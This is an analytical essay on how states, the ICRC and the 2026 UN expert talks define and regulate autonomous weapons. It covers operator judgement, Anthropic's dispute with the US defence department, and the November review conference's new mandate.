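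The weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects. Phalanx needs no such review, but a new American weapon that worked like Harpy would need it. These exemptions roughly match the risk, because few civilians are near the targets of a ship's gun. But the directive does not define how much judgement is "appropriate", so the protection it gives depends largely on the three officials who sign.

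### Whether operators can exercise judgement

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that operators can exercise the judgement that such rules rely on. She is concerned with weapons whose software finds the targets, even if a person approves the attack. One example is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could manually. The software lists objects of interest for the crew to choose from.

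Schwarz cites research suggesting that people working with computers often reason quickly and out of habit rather than slowly and deliberately. When they do, they accept the suggestion on the screen and stop looking for evidence against it. Experience with a system might help, but frequent software updates can make an operator's understanding of it outdated.

Operators may also know too little to object. Someone who receives an order from a human commander may know that commander's training and prejudices and can take them into account, but would find it much harder to know what prejudices a neural network has picked up from its data. Operators may also have no time to think, since Phalanx completes an engagement within seconds. Schwarz worries that soldiers who work like this will gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing. She still thinks "meaningful human control"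 is useful as a legal concept, because it keeps at least some human involvement.

Her objection is strong against any rule that treats a click on a target as proof of judgement, but weaker against decisions made before launch, when a commander may have hours to study an area and can keep the weapon away from a village without understanding its software. The objection also reveals a weakness in the directive. If a crew picks a target from a machine's list, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, even though the crew may be doing little more than agreeing with the software.

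Better design could help close this gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a military fields a system. The group wants the Pentagon to certify each system before awarding a contract, using a standard document that lists its training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses.

### Anthropic's objection

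A dispute in February 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may set its own limits. The US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Anthropic's stated objection to the weapons is based on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that the leading AI systems at the time were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He also wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional soldiers,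 and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

Better technology and safeguards could remove both reasons. The company also offered to help perfect the weapons, which suggests that it did not think delegation was wrong in itself. It argued differently about mass domestic surveillance, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed less about whether to build such weapons with current models than about who should have the power to rule them out. The disagreement still had practical consequences, because a contract for all lawful purposes could eventually have covered autonomous weapons, which the directive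 allows if they pass its reviews.

### The ICRC's combination

The ICRC's proposal uses all three approaches. It would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which is a threshold based on how the system behaves. It would also ban weapons that target people, largely because of the ICRC's ethical concerns about delegation. For the remaining weapons, it would reduce risk by limiting targets, time, area and situation, and include human judgement by requiring that a person supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time.

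In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC repeated the call to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and recommended restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature. A farmhouse becomes one only through its use, for example while a sniper is firing from it, and recognising that takes more judgement. The restriction would therefore keep some of the hardest decisions away from machines, but an attack on a tank would still require assessing who is near it.

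The table applies four of these rules to the same weapons, reading China's list as requiring all five features.

| Weapon | British definition (2017) | China's list (2022) | US directive (2023) | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Not autonomous | Acceptable | Exempt from senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Harpy | Not autonomous | Probably acceptable | Would need senior review | Allowed only within strict limits |
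| Drone that searches for riflemen and has an off switch | Not autonomous | Acceptable | Would need senior review | Banned |
| Weapon that keeps learning in unpredictable ways but has an off switch | Depends on what it understands | Acceptable | Would need senior review and might well fail | Banned |

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so it is unclear where a ban on unpredictable weapons should begin. They add that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. Their objection does not defeat the ICRC's proposal, but it shows that applying the word "sufficiently" requires a decision about risk. Someone would have to decide how well a commander must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, and the standard should probably be stricter for a weapon that can reach a town.

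### What the Geneva group agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

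Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a few days later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is an automatic transcript, not an official record. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to it. They require control and human judgement to ensure that its use complies with that law. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, supported by a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects.

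The threshold for counting as a lethal autonomous weapon is low. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covered a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Another United Nations transcript shows that, on the last day of the talks, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the revised wording depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals based on the purpose for which a system was designed. A drone that can complete an attack alone would therefore seem to qualify even if its makers expect an operator to approve every strike.

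The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", whose meaning is unclear in the American directive. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, as Harpy does. It is still unclear how the definition applies when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

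Reaching agreement required concessions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair removed a paragraph on 3 September because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair also replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand a weapon with a requirement that they can understand it, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. The new requirement is weaker, since commanders could meet it without understanding the weapon.

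The wording on human judgement was also in dispute. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the chair's April statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the law. The United States had consistently opposed fixed formulas of this kind, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Every state in the group could accept the September text, but Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon.

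### Two more years

The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the experts are due to advise on the instrument's legal status in 2028, and that one option is a new protocol that binds the states that join it.

The verb in the mandate was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni. The parties settled on a word that English-language reports give as "develop" or "elaborate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", and Anews quotes her as saying that the path to a binding instrument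 is "still open". The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much unresolved. Austria told the September meeting that states need legal clarity because many national interpretations could undermine the law, and that the technology is advancing too fast for further deliberation. The UN human rights office said before the conference that armed groups and criminals might increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

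Russia replied in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could do less harm than others, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty, and does not want the report to restrict legitimate research or oblige states to share source code and training data. China welcomed the report and said it supports the continuous development of rules by consensus, but did not commit to a treaty at that meeting.

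Russia is right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but that does not answer Austria's concern. If each state sets its own minimum level of sensor confidence before a weapon fires, civilians' protection will depend on who attacks them. The claim that these weapons would reduce harm is about r2, so it needs evidence for particular weapons in particular places.

Press accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, but reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, add Israel to the opponents of binding commitments. The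 News International also reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, which may explain why advocacy groups mainly blamed it.

These accounts can all be true, because the convention works by consensus and a single objection can block a decision. The evidence is strongest for Russia, whose delegate had stated its opposition to new restrictions in September. It is harder to establish how much each country contributed to the final wording, because the parties excluded observers from many of the discussions.

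Support for negotiations had grown during the year. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By its count, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference in November. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The coalition has named the Assembly as another place to start negotiations. A treaty made there could go ahead without Russia or the United States but would not bind them unless they joined.
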